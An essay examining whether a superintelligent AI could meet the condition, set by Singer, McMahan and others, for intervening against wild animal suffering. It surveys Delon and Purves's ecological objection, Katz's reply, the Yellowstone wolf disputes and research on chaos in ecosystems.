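# Superintelligent AI and the ecological objection to reducing wild animal suffering

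## Wild animal suffering and the argument from ignorance

Wild animal suffering is the suffering of animals that live outside human control. Hunger, thirst, disease, parasites, weather, injury and predation cause most of it. Philosophers who write about it mostly ask whether humans should try to prevent it by changing wild populations or habitats on a large scale, for the animals' own sake. In this debate, "intervention" means a change of that kind, not the rescue of single animals. Delon and Purves (2018), in *Wild Animal Suffering is Intractable*, set aside acts such as freeing a fawn from an icy lake or feeding birds in winter, because these prevent only a tiny fraction of the suffering in the wild.

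Several of the philosophers who take this suffering most seriously nevertheless oppose intervention, at least for now. Their reason is ignorance. An ecosystem is a community of organisms together with its physical surroundings, and its parts depend on one another in ways that people understand poorly. Remove a predator, and its prey may multiply until they starve. The ecological objection is the claim that we should not intervene because ecosystems are too complex for us to know that intervention would do more good than harm. It is an argument from ignorance in the literal sense. (Logicians also use that phrase for a fallacy, that of believing a claim because nobody has disproved it. The ecological objection does not commit it.)

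### Why most wild animals die young

Measured by the number of animals affected, most wild animal suffering comes from the way many species reproduce, although writers on the subject often illustrate it with lions and gazelles. An r-strategist is a species that has very many offspring, most of which die young. Most fish, frogs and insects are r-strategists, as are many small reptiles and mammals. In population biology, r stands for the rate at which a population can grow. K-strategists, such as elephants and apes, have few offspring and look after each of them for a long time. Many species fall somewhere between the two.

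The early deaths follow from simple arithmetic. Suppose a female frog lays 2,000 eggs over her life and the frog population stays the same size. On average, two of the 2,000 live to breed, replacing her and a mate, and the other 1,998 die before breeding. Removing one cause of death doesn't change that proportion for long. If a predator disappears, more tadpoles survive until food runs short or a disease spreads through the crowded pond. Only a fall in births would lower the number of early deaths permanently, since no population can grow forever. For this reason, the philosopher Kyle Johannsen has proposed reducing the fertility of r-strategists with gene drives, genetic edits that pass to nearly all of a carrier's offspring instead of about half.

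Delon and Purves take an example from Johannsen that is based on a field study of the common wall lizard in southwestern France, published by the ecologists Barbault and Mou in 1988. Of 194 lizards that survived their first year, 48, or about one in four, reached sexual maturity. The count starts after the first year, so it leaves out the eggs and hatchlings that died earlier. The wall lizard is not an extreme case, since it lays only a handful of eggs at a time, while many fish lay thousands.

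The figures measure deaths rather than suffering. Johannsen conjectures that the great majority of the lizards that died young met "abysmal" fates, while Delon and Purves agree only that this may be true of many of them. The inference from early death to suffering is weaker still for animals that die sooner. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering*, Brian Tomasik writes that almost all the young of r-selected species die within days or weeks of birth, "possibly painfully". He is right to say "possibly", because how much a fish larva a few days old can feel, if anything, is an open scientific question.

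There are so many wild animals that the problem remains serious even under a good deal of such doubt. Delon and Purves cite Tomasik's rough estimates of 60 billion land birds, 100 billion land mammals, a trillion reptiles, a trillion amphibians and 10 trillion fish living in the wild, which total about 12 trillion animals without counting insects. Tomasik also believes that most of these lives are not worth living. Other writers dispute this, but the case for caring about wild animals does not depend on it, just as a doctor need not show that a patient's life contains more pain than pleasure before treating the patient's pain.

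### Which beings count

How much this matters morally depends on whose experiences matter. Sentientism is the view that all beings able to have good or bad experiences, and only those beings, matter morally for their own sake. On this view a lizard matters in itself, unlike a river. A species feels nothing, so it matters only because of how its existence affects individual animals and people. Many environmentalists instead hold that species or wild places have value of their own.

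Sentientism determines which beings matter morally but leaves open how much they matter. Many sentientists add a principle of equal consideration, as does *Animal Ethics in the Wild* (2022), a book on intervention in nature. It argues that equal suffering deserves equal consideration whatever the species, so our reasons to relieve an animal's suffering are as strong as our reasons to relieve the same suffering in a human. Even if each animal in Tomasik's estimate had only a thousandth of the moral weight of a human, together they would have as much weight as 12 billion people, more than are alive today.

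### From Ritchie's joke to the conditional claim

The idea that people might have to protect prey from predators began as a way to mock animal rights. In the 1903 edition of *Natural Rights*, the Scottish philosopher David George Ritchie argued that if animals had rights, humans would have to defend the weak ones against the strong, and blackbirds would have to answer for eating worms. He meant this as a *reductio ad absurdum*, expecting readers to find the consequence ridiculous and give up the idea of animal rights.

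That argument does not involve ecology. The Australian philosopher Peter Singer, a defender of animals, brought ecology into the debate when he answered the same challenge. In April 1973 he published an essay, "Animal Liberation", in an American magazine, and a reader, David Rosinger, wrote in to ask whether humans had a duty to stop the lion from killing the gazelle. In Rosinger and Singer (1973), *Food for Thought*, Singer replied that lions have no obligations because they cannot consider their conduct from a moral point of view, but that this leaves open whether humans should prevent an evil they do not cause. He thought that in practice they should not, because the record of human attempts to mold nature suggested that interference was more likely to increase animal suffering than reduce it, and nobody could be sure of the long-term consequences of stopping lions from hunting.

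Singer then answered what he called a purely hypothetical question, though he remarked that it might be politic to refuse. He thought it would be right to interfere if we could be "reasonably certain" that some way of doing so would greatly reduce killing and suffering in the long run. He added that this conclusion followed from his general moral views and not from rejecting prejudice against other species, a qualification that later discussions often drop. Someone who believed in natural rights could reject that prejudice just as firmly and still hold that humans have no right to impose their designs on other animals.

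He returned to the matter in *Animal Liberation* (1975), the book that grew out of the essay. There he considered the short answer that people who give up their claim to dominion over other species have no right to interfere with them. He found this too simple, because humans sometimes know better than the animals what is about to happen to them, and standing by could then be callous. He argued against a scheme as large as eliminating carnivores by pointing to humans' poor record of intervening in ecosystems.

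The New York Review of Books, which had printed the exchange with Rosinger, printed another in August 1992. Michael Raynor, a Canadian reader who had watched wolves bring down moose, offered a version of Ritchie's reductio, arguing that if suffering is the reason not to eat animals, activists ought to be changing the diet of wolves. Singer answered that the consequences were "not absurd, just largely unachievable". He held that people should stop animals from making other animals suffer where they can do so without further harmful consequences. But he was scathing about anyone who thought people could do so now, and recalled those who had tried to rearrange nature by introducing a few rabbits or letting goats run wild. Ritchie and Raynor needed the consequence to be morally absurd, but Singer conceded only that it was impractical, which is a fact about human abilities and could change.

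The American philosopher Jeff McMahan (2010) considers that change in *The Meat Eaters*. He asks readers to suppose that people could gradually bring about the extinction of carnivorous species and replace them with new herbivorous ones, or could genetically alter carnivores so that their descendants ate plants. He concedes that attempting either would be unwise given the present state of science. One of the milder outcomes he imagines is that herbivores, freed from predators, would breed until they overcrowded their land, then die of starvation and disease, more slowly and in greater numbers than before.

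McMahan goes further because human choices already decide which species survive. People are driving many thousands of species to extinction as a side effect of getting richer. If they ever chose to limit the damage, they might have to choose which species to spare, and could favour herbivores. Science might also advance enough for people to remove or replace species while being highly confident about the short- and long-term effects. He argues that we should be clear beforehand about which values ought to guide such choices. He concludes that we have reason to desire the extinction of all carnivorous species, provided that it causes no ecological upheaval more harmful than predation itself. This is a weaker claim than saying we have a duty to bring about their extinction. McMahan says only that we have a moral reason to prevent suffering we are not responsible for, and he grants that this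 reason is weaker than our reason not to cause harm.

These writers agree that we should prevent wild suffering if we could do so without risking ecological disaster. The wording follows Johannsen. Delon and Purves report that those who write about intervention uniformly accept something like this claim. They accept it too, although they argue that nobody can meet the condition now or in the foreseeable future. The agreement is limited, because Delon and Purves leave aside philosophers who deny any general duty to intervene, for instance because they think that wild animals form sovereign communities. Singer's remark about natural rights points the same way. The claim has also been easy to accept because no one has been in a position to act on it.

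### The argument in premises

Put together, the conditional claim and the plea of ignorance make a short argument:

1. Suffering is bad, whatever its cause.
2. We should intervene to prevent it if we can be confident of not making things worse, and only if we can.
3. We cannot be confident of not making things worse.
4. Therefore we should not intervene.

McMahan defends the first premise by saying that if suffering is bad for animals when humans cause it, it is also bad for them when other animals cause it. A reader who commented on the National Humanities Center's copy of *The Meat Eaters* objected that the essay depends on this inference and that McMahan never justifies it. The reader argued that suffering is morally troubling because of the agent who needlessly creates it, and that a killing with no responsible agent is neither moral nor immoral. This objection would succeed against the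 claim that the wolf does wrong, but Premise 1 concerns only whether the moose's condition is bad. Most people already think it is bad when an earthquake buries a village, even though no one is responsible.

The conclusion depends on the "only if" in premise 2. Without it, our lack of confidence would show that we lacked one reason for intervening, not that intervention was wrong. The "if" supports the conditional claim, and makes the argument favor intervention for anyone who does have the confidence. It is also more open to challenge, because people who think that wild nature has value in itself, or that doing harm is much worse than allowing it, will want to add conditions besides confidence.

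Johannsen writes of "ecological disaster", while Delon and Purves put the constraint in terms of making matters worse, and an event can be one without being the other. Tomasik has argued that habitat loss generally reduces wild animal suffering, because fewer animals are then born. If he is right, an event that any ecologist would call a disaster might count as an improvement if only suffering is measured. A sentientist judges outcomes by how sentient beings fare, including humans, and the state of the ecosystem matters because their welfare depends on it.

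Ignorance enters the argument at premise 3, which Delon and Purves defend by appeal to the complexity of ecosystems. This is also the only premise about what the intervener can do. A lizard's death is equally bad whoever might prevent it, and the rule that connects confidence with duty is the same for every intervener, but confidence varies with the intervener's skill. A passer-by with no medical training ought not to open a patient's chest, while a surgeon with the same principles may be obliged to. In the same way, the argument that implies humans should leave the wild alone could imply that a more capable intervener should act.

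The intervener here is a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive work but still bound by physical law. It could reason faster than any team of ecologists and consider more evidence at once. It would still need instruments to learn where the animals are and how they fare, and energy and machinery to intervene. The definition doesn't include any values, so a superintelligence might understand a forest completely and have no concern for anything that lives there.

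A superintelligent AI's abilities might make premise 3 false, but greater intelligence does not guarantee this. If people fail to predict ecosystems because their theories are crude and their data thin, a better mind with better data could succeed. But some of the difficulty may lie in the ecosystems themselves, which could behave in ways that no reasoner can foresee for long. Neither Singer, who asked for reasonable certainty, nor McMahan, who asked for a high degree of confidence, required a forecast of every birth and death. An intervener might meet their standards by knowing that suffering would fall, without knowing which animals would be spared.

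This leaves two questions. Does premise 3 fail for a superintelligence, so that it could be confident of reducing wild animal suffering without making things worse? If it does, what follows for the many people who want nature preserved and would still want that even if the argument from ignorance no longer applied?

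## What the ecological objection claims, part by part

Whether a superintelligence could be confident of reducing wild animal suffering depends partly on why humans cannot be. Delon and Purves give the fullest account of the reasons, arguing that the nature of ecosystems leaves people with no reason to predict that large interventions would reduce suffering instead of adding to it. Katz (2025), in *The Ethical Implications of Wild Animal Suffering for Conservation and Wildlife Management*, disputes their conclusion but calls theirs by far the most powerfully elaborated case against such interventions. Their claim rests on several difficulties, and a superintelligence would find some of them much easier to overcome than others.

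### Two plans for editing wild animals

Delon and Purves test their argument on Johannsen's plan to lower the fertility of r-strategists with gene drives, and on a plan to turn predators into herbivores, which McMahan suggested and the British philosopher David Pearce worked out in more detail. They chose these two because supporters claim that people would not have to keep managing nature afterwards, and because any attempt large enough to matter would probably resemble them.

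Most animals carry two copies of each chromosome and pass on one at random, so an edit on one copy reaches about half of the young. A gene drive reaches more than half because it includes the instructions for CRISPR, a molecular tool that cuts DNA at a chosen sequence. CRISPR cuts the matching place on the other chromosome, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into it. The animal then carries the drive on both chromosomes, so its young inherit the drive whichever one they receive.

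Suppose that 1 percent of the gene copies in a population carry a drive that always copies itself and doesn't affect its carriers' survival or fertility. An ordinary edit would stay at about 1 percent. If the animals mate at random, the share of copies without the drive is squared each generation, falling from 0.99 to 0.98, then 0.96, then 0.92. After nine generations, more than 99 percent of the copies carry the drive. A drive that lowered fertility would spread more slowly, because its carriers would have fewer young.

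Delon and Purves accept that gene drives are promising but list some limits. The drives work only in species that reproduce sexually, so they cannot alter bacteria or viruses. Natural selection may remove the edited trait, and a drive could take decades or centuries to spread through a long-lived species. Katz adds that nobody has yet tried one in the wild, which he attributes more to social and ethical concerns than to a lack of scientific evidence.

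Pearce's proposal would use similar editing to suppress the urge to hunt while keeping the other traits a carnivore needs to flourish. People could feed the animals meat grown from cells, or alter their bodies more deeply so that they could live on plants. Johannsen's proposal would also have to feed predators, because they would starve if their prey had far fewer young, and he suggests engineering plants that carnivores can eat. Delon and Purves reply that the predators would also have to want to eat the plants and stop hunting. That would take a separate edit, since well-fed house cats still kill. The new plants might crowd out native ones, and the former predators might end up competing with their former prey for food.

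### Why an edited ecosystem might be fragile

The simplest reason for doubt is past experience. Industrial farming produced high yields in the twentieth century, but it also thinned the topsoil and created dead zones in the water. Katz gives the example of New Zealand, where people introduced rabbits for food and sport, then stoats to control the rabbits, and the stoats ate the native birds. He doubts that such cases tell us much about interventions for the animals' own sake, because ecology was a young science when the stoats arrived in the 1800s, and the people who released them were not trying to improve the lives of wild animals. His reply is fair about suffering, since nobody measured how the stoats changed the total amount of it. But those people did intend to reduce the number of rabbits, and they failed to foresee what else the stoats would eat.

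Delon and Purves rely more heavily on recent ecology. Many ecologists now think that an ecosystem can persist in any of several states, called regimes, with thresholds between them. The older view was that ecosystems settle into a balance and return to it after a shock. Resilience is the amount of disturbance an ecosystem can absorb before it crosses a threshold, and a regime shift is the abrupt move to another state.

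Yellowstone National Park in the western United States may be an example of hysteresis, the ecologists' term for when a system doesn't recover along the path by which it declined. People had wiped out the park's wolves by the 1920s, and elk then browsed the willows along the streams so heavily that they helped to drive out the beavers. *The strength of the Yellowstone trophic cascade after wolf reintroduction* (Ripple, Beschta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the streams then cut deeper into their beds and the water table sank, so the willows were further from the water and struggled to grow. Wolves have been back since the 1990s, but their return did not restore the water table.

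Resilience depends partly on functional redundancy, meaning that several species do the same job and can make up for the loss of one. Delon and Purves argue that reprogramming a predator to eat plants leaves fewer animals doing its old job. The effects could be especially large for a keystone species, one on which much of the ecosystem depends, such as the Siberian tiger.

Lower fertility removes a different kind of protection, because r-strategists survive hard times by having many young. Suppose a frog lays 2,000 eggs over her life and an edit reduces this to 200. In ordinary conditions, two of her young may still live to breed, so early deaths fall from 1,998 to 198. But if droughts kill 999 of every 1,000 young, however many there are, the unedited frog still leaves two breeding offspring on average, while the edited frog leaves 0.2 and her population collapses. Elephants manage with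 few young because each young elephant is much better able to survive hardship, an advantage the edited frog's young would lack.

### History, side effects and human choices

Delon and Purves also describe ecosystems as path dependent, meaning that several futures are possible at any time and the odds of each depend on how the ecosystem started and what has happened to it since. Two ponds with the same frogs today may respond differently to the same edit because one of them dried out a century ago.

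This mixes two difficulties that matter very differently here. Someone who knew about the old drought could take it into account, so part of the trouble is missing records. If the same pond with the same history could still go either way, no amount of knowledge would settle which way it would go. Delon and Purves write of the "indeterministic nature of ecosystems", which suggests the second. But most of their evidence would look the same if ecosystems followed strict laws from starting conditions that nobody had measured. (Strict laws do not guarantee a long forecast either, because in chaotic systems tiny differences grow quickly.)

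Gene drives add further uncertainties. Geneticists could release a reversal drive to overwrite a drive that went wrong, but this might not undo the ecological damage, and Katz points out that a vulnerable species might be extinct by then. Side effects may also combine. Ten drives in ten species make 45 pairs that could interact, and a hundred drives make 4,950, not counting larger groups. Delon and Purves conclude that the more comprehensive the response to wild animal suffering, the greater the chance of a major misstep.

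Climate change may make the ecosystem that an intervener studies today radically different in 20, 50 or 100 years. Populations with few young usually adapt to such changes less easily. How much the climate changes depends on people's emissions and the technologies they adopt, which Delon and Purves consider practically impossible to predict. They quote the philosopher Dale Jamieson, who holds that what humans will do is indeterminate as well as unknown, because the effects of a technology depend on decisions that people have not yet made. For example, conservationists might move pikas, small mammals that live on cold mountains, to a cooler region in the north. If a country then tried to cool the planet artificially, rainfall might change and make the pikas' new home uninhabitable.

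The pika example shows that the argument also applies to ordinary conservation, since moving pikas has nothing to do with suffering. Delon and Purves concede that their reasoning may undermine many such interventions. They answer that people who value healthy ecosystems for their own sake can still justify measures that increase resilience, whether or not suffering falls. Sentientists can't use this justification, because they don't value ecosystems for their own sake.

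Their last argument concerns the limits of models. In 1966 the biologist Richard Levins argued that, because people can observe and compute only so much, a scientific model has to give up some precision, generality or realism to gain more of the others. A detailed model of one lake does not apply to the next, and a general model of predators and prey is too simple to forecast what will happen in any particular place. Delon and Purves see some hope in conclusions that hold across many models, such as the Volterra principle that killing predators and prey indiscriminately tends to raise the number of prey relative to predators. But they think forecasting suffering would take much more precision.

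Levins's trade-off comes from practical limits, and a superintelligence would face looser ones. It could build and run a detailed model of each lake, and it might be able to use models too complicated for humans. But someone would still have to measure how strongly the species in each lake affect one another.

### From a damaged ecosystem to more suffering

All these grounds concern the predictability of ecosystems, while the conclusion concerns suffering. Delon and Purves connect the two by saying that the state of an ecosystem partly determines how well its animals live. They also call the relation between ecosystem integrity and wild animal welfare "largely unexplored", and say that the amount of suffering varies greatly among degraded states. So a regime shift might leave the animals better or worse off. Katz thinks the difficulty is more fundamental, because even a perfect forecast of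 every population would not tell us which animals are sentient, how intensely they suffer, or whether their lives are worth living.

Uncertainty about an edit's effects isn't by itself a reason against making it. Suppose an edit will certainly spare a million tadpoles an early death, and its unforeseen effects are as likely to be good as bad, and equally large either way. The unforeseen effects cancel out on average, so the million tadpoles remain a reason to go ahead. Opposing the edit because of uncertainty requires a reason to think its unforeseen effects would do more harm than good on average.

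Delon and Purves find such a reason in the work of Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, two philosophers who argue in *Unfit for the Future* (2012) that it is generally much easier to harm than to benefit. A driver can easily kill a crowd with a car, for example, but has few ways to save that many lives with it. Persson and Savulescu apply this to ecosystems, where they expect unforeseen effects to be mostly harmful.

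The larger the possible harm relative to the possible gain, the more confident an intervener needs to be. Let G be the gain if an intervention succeeds, L the loss if it fails, and p the chance of success. On average the intervention produces pG − (1 − p)L, which is positive only if p is greater than L/(G + L). With a gain of 100 and a loss of 300, the intervener must be more than 300/400, or 75 percent, sure of success. If the loss were 900, it would have to be more than 90 percent sure. If the gain and loss were equal, it would have to be more than 50 percent sure.

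The numbers are only illustrations, but they show how much depends on the claim about harm. Delon and Purves hold that interventions are as likely to worsen wild animal suffering as to ease it, so the chance of success is about one half. That is far below the 75 percent needed when a failure would do three times as much harm as a success would do good, but it is the break-even point when the stakes are equal. Delon and Purves would set the threshold higher still for anyone who thinks that causing harm is worse than allowing it. Greater intelligence could help by raising the chance of success and by designing interventions that do less damage when they fail. Reducing the possible loss from 300 to 100 would lower the threshold from 75 percent to 50.

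How well the claim about harm applies to nature depends on how good conditions already are. Persson and Savulescu had in mind the Earth's "comparatively well-ordered ecological systems". A healthy person has more to lose than to gain from a random drug, but the balance is different for someone who is already dying. Katz argues that even well-conserved ecosystems are bad places for most of their inhabitants, since natural selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants, even when their welfare is very poor. In a pond where 1,998 of 2,000 tadpoles die young, it's less obvious that a change would probably make things worse, though it could if the tadpoles died more slowly or if there were more of them.

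### Acting in ignorance already

The economist Tyler Cowen raised several objections to this kind of reasoning in 2003. The most general is that people already intervene in nature all the time, knowing and caring little about the effects. If ignorance ruled out helping animals, it would equally count against every other policy, including leaving nature alone. Delon and Purves admit that some interventions may be negligible compared with climate change. But they reply that others would make ecosystems less predictable, and that acting blindly now does not justify doing more of it. Their reply seems right about gene drives, which could add new risks to the old ones. Cowen's point still rules out assuming that doing nothing has known and acceptable results.

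Cowen also asked about small interventions. Delon and Purves don't object to those, since freeing one deer from a fence will not cause a regime shift. Katz thinks that rescues often just shift the hardship to other animals, because a rescued animal competes with them for the same food. For example, he says that feeding stray cats helps little in the long run unless somebody also neuters them.

In an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering, Tomasik compares ecosystems with the human body. He imagines a world in which people study disease out of detached curiosity and think any treatment foolish, because each molecule in the body affects so many others. A temperature change of a few degrees or a little too much acid can kill. Yet doctors treat high blood pressure and depression, often with few side effects, because people found the harm from leaving them untreated too great. He makes similar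 points about the weather, the climate and national economies, and concludes that our ignorance about ecosystems is mostly due to a lack of research and is not an intrinsic barrier.

The comparison with medicine is a good reply to the claim that complexity by itself makes improvement impossible, but it is less useful for judging how hard ecosystems are to improve. Doctors can give a drug to a thousand patients and a placebo to a thousand others, and human bodies are similar enough for the results to apply to the next patient, but ecologists rarely have a thousand similar forests to compare. Tomasik grants that ecosystems are harder to experiment on than bodies, and that this is one reason medicine may be the easier task. His example from economics is weaker. He describes a model with over 5,000 equations that economists have used to advise on taxes and trade, but governments can use a model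 even if it is inaccurate.

### Katz's two penalties

Katz has since published his reply to Delon and Purves in the Journal of Applied Philosophy as *Wild Animal Suffering Is Not Intractable* (2026). He argues that research for the sake of some distant future is not enough, because huge numbers of animals are suffering now. He therefore looks for a rule that would allow some interventions despite incomplete knowledge. The rule takes the expected benefit to animals and subtracts two penalties for ecological risk.

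Katz works out the penalty for irreversibility in the thesis. Some changes, such as the extinction of a species or the salting of soil, are difficult or impossible to undo. Katz compares species and soils to Lego pieces, because each lost piece limits what people could build later, when they will know more about how to help. He writes the expected welfare of an intervention as W − λ × (irreversibility premium), where W is the expected benefit, λ is the risk of an irreversible change, and the premium is the value of the future options that such a change would destroy. Suppose W is 10 and the premium is 300. With a risk of 2 percent, the result is 10 − 6 = 4, so the intervention is worthwhile. With a risk of 5 percent, it is 10 − 15 = −5, so the intervention is not worthwhile. Katz doesn't supply real numbers, and he says anyone acting soon would have to rely on best guesses.

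Wild Animal Initiative (2019), a research organisation, had already recommended avoiding changes that are hard to reverse and of uncertain value, to keep options open. It added that interventions that last without human help become more attractive if future humans are likely to be less capable. Conversely, if a superintelligence may exist in a few decades, people have an extra reason not to destroy species now, because the superintelligence could make better use of them. Once it exists, keeping options open should become less valuable, because it will gain less by waiting if it has already learned most of what it can. Some value would remain, since even a superintelligence might be unable to rebuild a species that had left no usable DNA.

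The penalty for disturbance is new in the article. Faunalytics' *Should Humans Prevent Wild Animal Suffering?*, a summary for animal advocates, explains that major disturbances tend to favour animals that breed fast and die young. If such lives are usually harsh, disturbing an ecosystem will tend to increase suffering even when some animals benefit. This supports the ecological objection with a reason to think that damaging an ecosystem is bad for the animals in it. Delon and Purves had left that reason mostly unexplored. The strength of the tendency still has to be measured.

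Katz then picks out interventions that should pass the test:

- vaccinating wild animals against the cruellest diseases, such as chronic wasting disease, which destroys the nervous system of deer over 15 to 34 months;
- eliminating parasites that cause great discomfort but matter little to the ecosystem, such as the warble fly, whose larvae burrow under the skin of deer and cattle;
- working in cities and other places that people have already changed heavily;
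- trying riskier measures on islands and in other isolated ecosystems.

He admits that vaccinated deer would multiply until something else limited their numbers, so some of the suffering would only change form. He expects a net benefit if the disease was among the worst ways to die.

On the two test cases, Katz is closer to Delon and Purves than the title of his article suggests. He rules out eradicating most predators for the foreseeable future, and also releasing ordinary gene drives over whole ecosystems. He is more open to drives that die out after a set number of generations, if small, contained trials come first. Delon and Purves also recommend small experiments before anything larger. They disagree mainly about whether measures of this size could ever together solve the problem.

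### Yellowstone's wolves thirty years later

Cowen's remaining objection was that people had eliminated wolves in Europe without an ecological disaster and, he thought, to the benefit of animals. Wolves were not reintroduced to Yellowstone because of any looming ecological problem, either. Delon and Purves answered that the effects on suffering are highly contentious. The recent research on Yellowstone shows that even the effects on plants are hard to establish.

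Wildlife officials released wolves in the park in 1995 and 1996. Many ecologists expected a trophic cascade, an effect of predators that passes down the food chain. Wolves would reduce browsing by elk, and willows and aspens would recover. Ripple and colleagues looked for this effect in 20 years of willow measurements. Average height rose from 92 centimetres in 2001 to 192 in 2020. They converted the heights into crown volume, the space that a plant's branches and leaves fill, with a formula in which volume grows roughly as height to the power 3.25, so a willow that doubles in height has about nine and a half times the volume. Average volume rose from 0.3 to 4.8 cubic metres, or about 1,500 percent. They ranked this increase above 82 percent of the cascades in a worldwide comparison.

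MacNulty, Cooper and colleagues replied in *Flawed analysis invalidates claim of a strong Yellowstone trophic cascade* (2025). Cooper, an ecologist, had helped to collect the heights. The group calls the calculation circular because the ecologists who devised the formula had themselves calculated each volume partly from height. That is true, so the volumes are not independent evidence of recovery. The formula still reflects how much wider taller willows are, since its exponent would be about 1 if they were no wider than short ones. Ripple defended the measure to IFLScience as a meaningful way to capture a plant's size and growth.

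Another of their criticisms is harder to answer. Only three of the 22 plots measured in 2020 had also been measured in 2001, so nobody knows how large the willows on the other 19 were at the start. If they were already bigger in 2001, the increase would look larger than it was. In 2024, another group of ecologists, Hobbs and colleagues, had concluded from the same height data that the cascade was weak. They also drew on an experiment. *Hot off the press*, a blog post by a researcher who helped set it up, describes how the team protected willows from browsing and gave them extra water behind simulated beaver dams. Hobbs and colleagues attributed the limited recovery to low groundwater and continued browsing by elk and bison.

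A similar dispute concerns aspens. In 2025 the ecologist Luke Painter and colleagues reported a 152-fold increase in the density of young aspens between 1997–98 and 2020–21. Their plots had no saplings at the start, and a ratio can't be calculated from zero, so they added half a sapling to each plot's count. MacNulty, Brice and colleagues (2025), in *Overstating trophic cascade strength following large carnivore restoration in Yellowstone*, found a mistake in the conversion to density. Half a sapling on a plot of 0.006 hectares is 83.3 per hectare, but Painter's team had used 9.6. The correction reduces the increase to 17.5-fold. The best fifth of the plots accounted for 79 percent of that average, and more than half had no saplings at the end. Painter told Mountain Journal that the recovery was patchy, but that a cascade need not happen everywhere to be significant.

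According to MacNulty, Brice and colleagues, researchers largely agree that some cascade occurred but disagree about how strong it was and how much of it to credit to the wolves. Cougars began to increase in the 1980s, grizzly bears also kill elk, and human hunters kill elk that leave the park. After nearly thirty years, ecologists still dispute the size of the effect on willows and aspens, even though Yellowstone is unusually well studied and these plants stay in place and are easy to count. None of these studies measured suffering, and nobody knows whether the wolves have made life better or worse overall for Yellowstone's animals.

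This supports Delon and Purves, but the disputes come largely from missing baselines and from the lack of a second Yellowstone without wolves for comparison. A superintelligence could have planned the measurements before the release and noticed at once that the figure of half a sapling was no longer correct, but it could not go back and measure the willows of 2001.

### What the intervener lacks

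Delon and Purves say that people need to develop measures and models that predict how an intervention will affect biodiversity, the workings of ecosystems and animal welfare, and they expressly leave open whether this is possible. They are tempted by the view that further research would achieve little, because wild animal suffering is a global problem and a model of one place would need extensive reworking to fit another. Much of that pessimism concerns what human researchers can do. The table sorts the grounds for pessimism by what an intervener lacks, and marks whether greater intelligence could supply it.

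| Ground for doubt | What the intervener lacks | Could greater intelligence supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Past failures | Theory, measurements | **Mostly.** It could build better theory, but past effects on welfare went unmeasured |
| Lost resilience and redundancy | Theory, measurements | **Partly.** Finding the thresholds also takes instruments in the field |
| Path dependence and regime shifts | Measurements, perhaps predictability in principle | **Partly.** Some records of the past are gone, and nobody can foresee pure chance |
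| Interacting side effects | Computation, measurements | **Partly.** It could compute the combinations, but only from measured interactions |
| Gene drives that spread too far or fade away | Precise tools | **Probably,** with time for trials |
| Climate change | Computation, knowledge of human choices | **Partly.** It could improve the climate models, but emissions depend on people |
| Future uses of technology | Knowledge of human choices | **Only in part.** People have not yet made many of the decisions |
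| Levins's trade-off | Computation, measurements | **Mostly,** if it has enough data for each place |
| Harming is easier than benefiting | Precise tools, theory | **Partly.** Skill makes failure rarer and less costly |
| Unclear link between ecosystems and suffering | Theory, measurements | **Unknown.** It depends on whether science can settle what other animals feel |

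## How far ahead an ecosystem can be predicted

More measurements and computing power would help an intervener much less if ecosystems are unpredictable in principle. The main reason to think they might be is chaos, in which small differences in a system's starting state grow exponentially. Even if a chaotic system follows strict laws with no element of chance, nobody can measure its starting state perfectly, so detailed forecasts fail after a limited time.

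### Why better measurement buys little time

Suppose a forecaster starts with an error δ in the size of a population. If the population is chaotic, the error after t days is about δe^(λt), where λ is the rate at which errors grow. Mathematicians call λ the Lyapunov exponent. If Δ is the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, the forecast fails at the time T when δe^(λT) = Δ. Solving for T gives:

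T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

If λ is 0.05 a day, errors double about every 14 days. If a forecast becomes useless once the error is as large as the population itself, a forecaster who knows the population to within 1 percent can predict it 20 × ln 100, or about 92 days, ahead. One who knows it to within one part in a million can predict it 20 × ln 1,000,000, or about 276 days, ahead. Measurements 10,000 times better therefore only triple the horizon, and each further tenfold improvement adds about 46 days.

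At that rate, a ten-year forecast would require a starting error of about one part in 10^79, which is roughly one atom among all those in the observable universe. The size of the population limits forecasts much sooner. If a pond contains a trillion algae, a forecaster who counts every one correctly can predict about 553 days ahead. Predicting further would also require knowing the condition of individual cells.

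In the formula, λ is a property of the ecosystem and Δ depends on what the forecast is for, so a more intelligent forecaster can predict further ahead mainly by reducing δ. The formula also gives an optimistic estimate, because it leaves out errors in the forecaster's knowledge of the laws and disturbances from outside the system.

### Chaos in a plankton tank

Benincà, Huisman and colleagues (2008), in *Chaos in a long-term experiment with a plankton community*, measured λ in a living food web. They put 90 litres of Baltic Sea water and a layer of sediment into a plastic cylinder 74 centimetres high, and kept the light and temperature steady. For 2,319 days they counted the bacteria, the algae and the tiny animals that ate them, usually twice a week, giving 690 data points for each of ten groups. Despite the steady conditions, the populations rose and fell over several powers of ten.

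The team then trained a neural network to predict the counts. Its forecasts explained 70 to 90 percent of the variation in most groups a few days ahead, but were much less accurate at 15 to 30 days. Random disturbances can also make forecasts decay in a system without chaos, so the team estimated λ in two ways. They first measured how quickly similar stretches of the record drew apart, which gave an average of 0.057 a day and nearly the same value for every group they could test. Noise can inflate that estimate, so they then calculated λ from the trained network, which gave 0.04 a day, with a lower bound of 0.03.

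A better forecaster could predict further than 15 to 30 days ahead. At 0.057 a day, an error grows only about five and a half times in 30 days, so the network's errors must have been large from the start. The formula suggests that someone with a perfect model who knew the same plankton to within 1 percent could have predicted about 81 days ahead, which is a real gain but only one of several weeks.

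But plankton have short generations, and Benincà and colleagues point out that their prediction horizon spans 5 to 15 of them. They find it "tempting to suggest" that many other food webs lose predictability over a similar number of generations. For an animal with a two-year generation, that would be 10 to 30 years, long enough to plan an intervention and see its first results. A single tank is weak evidence for a rule about all food webs, though a wider survey also found slower chaos in larger animals.

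### Chaos in wild populations

That survey covered populations outside the laboratory, where ecologists had long thought chaos was rare. According to Quanta Magazine (2022), earlier studies found it in only about 10 percent of populations because they modelled each population from its own past size and left out influences such as rainfall and other species. Tanya Rogers, Bethany Johnson and Stephan Munch looked again in 2022 with more flexible methods. They first tested six methods on simulated populations whose behaviour they knew, and discarded three that either missed most of the chaotic cases or classed most of the non-chaotic ones as chaotic.

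They applied the remaining three methods to 172 field records, each with between 30 and 197 counts. The most reliable method classified 34 percent of the records as chaotic, and the other two classified 41 and 51 percent. When they limited the most reliable method to a population's last count, it classified only about 10 percent as chaotic, which probably explains why earlier studies found so little chaos.

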